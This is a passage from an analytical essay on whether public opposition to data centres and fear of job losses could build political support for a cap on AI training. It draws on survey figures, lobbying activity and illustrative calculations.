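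Politicians may still believe that AI mattered, and that belief can influence how they vote. The new members include Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado. Some candidates backed by Leading the Future also favour regulation. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that its donors oppose.

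Lobbyists can do more to block a law than to win an election. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 Senate votes. That rule lets 41 senators block a new restriction, though it would also protect an existing one from repeal. Public dislike of AI would therefore help most in defending a restriction already in place, and nobody has yet enacted a national one.

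Public First might not spend its money defending a cap on model size. Its donors include Anthropic, a leading AI developer that has weakened its own pledge to pause. The group could sincerely support audits and incident reports while opposing such a cap.

### Would this opposition protect a cap on training?

Most of the resistance to AI so far is about local effects. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities (*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, The Conversation, 2026). When asked to explain their views, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers. A developer could address many of the local complaints with quieter cooling, recycled water and its own power supply, while a cap on AI training would do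 little for residents disturbed by fan noise.

These answers may understate how much people dislike the technology itself. In CBS News's exit poll, voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Some people in Cygnal's focus groups called the buildings "soulless" and were unmoved when told that data centres also support Netflix and satellite navigation. Concessions on water or noise would not satisfy them.

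Developers can also build elsewhere. In May, large projects totalling more than 12 gigawatts were waiting to join New York's grid. By the autumn, the Texas queue was 474 gigawatts. Most of that is hypothetical, but even 5% of it would be about 24 gigawatts, roughly twice New York's whole queue. Local vetoes do little to stop a company that needs approval from only one place. If each of 50 suitable counties independently had a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refused would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A state or national moratorium would prevent developers from moving a project elsewhere within its borders, but they could still build outside them.

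If enough places refused data centres, these limits could slow frontier AI without mentioning it. They would also have an advantage over a cap on training, because they would slow the build-up of unused hardware that companies could turn to training once the restriction ended. But companies short of computing power might reserve it for their largest training runs and raise prices for ordinary users, which would slow the economic benefits more than the dangerous research.

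Job losses could produce much larger opposition to AI than nuclear power or GM crops faced, since neither threatened many people's wages. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of American workers in 2026 worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. That is about 43 million of the roughly 160 million Americans in work. The fear is spread across regions and occupations, so almost every member of Congress would hear about it.

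Whether those workers could outweigh the people who gain depends on how many others think they could be next. Suppose a new model replaced 20 million workers who earn $50,000 each and did their work for $200 billion instead of $1 trillion. The workers find other jobs at $35,000, so each loses $15,000. If the $800 billion saving is spread over the country's other 250 million adults, each gains $3,200. If another 60 million workers think they have a one-in-four chance of the same $15,000 loss, each expects to lose $3,750, which is more than the gain, so they side with the 20 million. Together, these 80 million people would still be a minority of adults, but they would have more at stake per person than most of those who gain. The gainers would also include a few companies with a lot of money to spend.

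These workers would support a cap only if they thought it would save their jobs. People whom existing models can replace would do better with rules like the dockworkers' and screenwriters'. A cap on training offers most to people the next model would replace. They are still employed and can belong to a union, so they are also easier to organise than people who have lost their jobs. Support for a cap could therefore be strongest shortly before the largest job losses, and weaken once a model that could do the work was in use.
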